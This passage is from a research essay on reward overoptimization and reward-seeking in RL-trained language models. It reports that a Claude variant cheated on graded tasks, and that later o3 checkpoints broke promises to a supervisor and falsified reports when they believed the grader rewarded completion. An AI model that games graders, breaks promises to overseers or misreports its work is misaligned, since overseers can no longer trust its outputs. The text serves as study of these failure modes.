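Harm therefore increases whenever harmful responses earn more proxy reward than average, even if gold reward is rising at the same time.

In the version of the three-response example where the base policy produces the bad third response once in 10,000 samples, gold reward under best-of-n peaks at 12 samples. At that point the bad response is twelve times as common, at 0.12%. If that response were dangerous, a developer who stopped at the peak would have made the system less safe than the base policy. Gold reward may also fall for reasons unrelated to safety, as when a model pads its essays.

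Even a gold score that weights harm heavily can fail to reveal an increase in rare harmful responses. Suppose each harmful response scores 10 standard deviations below the others, and their share rises from 0.01% to 1%. The average falls by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which a modest improvement in ordinary responses can offset. The sample may also contain no harmful responses. If one response in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 256, the number Rafailov and colleagues used for each win rate they reported, will contain none 77% of the time.

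*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies the same mechanism with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates the spread of a trait to its covariance with reproductive success. In training, reward takes the place of reproductive success. In the paper's simulation, a small policy learned with GRPO, and the reward depended on the quality of each action. One trait was correlated with quality but was not part of the reward function, which was the same in every run. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. A harmful trait could spread in the same way while quality improves, even if the proxy scores quality correctly.

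Safety results can also depend on the test setting, so a score from one setting can give the wrong impression of another. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments it could find, many of which encouraged cheating. The model cheated on graded tasks. On safety tests that did not involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it did no worse than the regular model and refused to help with a terrorist plot. It could fail such tests when the prompt said that a grader would score the response and the grader was clearly visible.

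### Training can change what the policy pursues

Exponential tilting changes the covariance between proxy and gold reward only by changing how often the same responses occur. Reinforcement learning may also change how the policy chooses its responses, for example by making it attend to what the grader rewards.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this in checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 with no safety training. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. To measure this, they made two copies of a checkpoint and trained each on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other's said the reverse.

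Both copies then took a coding test in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but needs the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards completion | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

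With further training, broken promises fell from 24% to 9% in the copies that believed the grader rewards honesty, but rose in the other copies. If the experimenters had tested only the first group, training would have seemed to make the model more honest. A gold curve measured under one belief about the grader may therefore be weak evidence about behaviour under another.

In preliminary tests, models that learned only what the grader rewards sometimes inferred that users wanted it too, so following the grader could have been an attempt to please users. The documents remove this explanation by giving the grader and leadership opposite wishes. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular authority, and it usually identified the right one. The main exception was the model trained to please users, which often appeared to favour the grader.

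They also found that the models increasingly sided with the grader on matters with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. This tendency grew on average across four checkpoints and 14 coding evaluations, while the way the models resolved conflicts between other authorities changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two. A second honesty test, in which the model must decide whether to falsify regulatory reports, again showed a small difference for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

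These findings weaken an assumption behind earlier gold curves. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that their formulas might fail for more capable ones. In the o3 run, both the early and the late checkpoint reasoned explicitly about graders in 30–32% of responses on tests designed to provoke such reasoning. The model's sensitivity to the grader grew a great deal between those checkpoints, so counting the responses with explicit reasoning about graders would have missed most of the change.

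The study measures sensitivity to the grader, not average gold reward, so it cannot show whether a gold curve would have peaked between the checkpoints. It also does not show that the proxy's errors changed. A model that follows the grader behaves well wherever the grader rewards the right thing, and the harm appears where the grader is wrong or the model misjudges what the grader rewards.

The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), the LessWrong user vigji repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project with a different model and training run, so it does not refute the o3 result. But it is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning makes models more reward-seeking.

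One possible explanation is the variety of the training tasks. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that more diverse training favours reasoning about reward, even if such reasoning is rare at the start. The comparison between o3 and Olmo does not test this hypothesis, because the two differ in many other ways.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for studying such changes by quantifying how different training pressures make a trait more or less common. Applying it to checkpoints that also have gold scores could show whether reward-seeking starts to spread before or after gold reward peaks.
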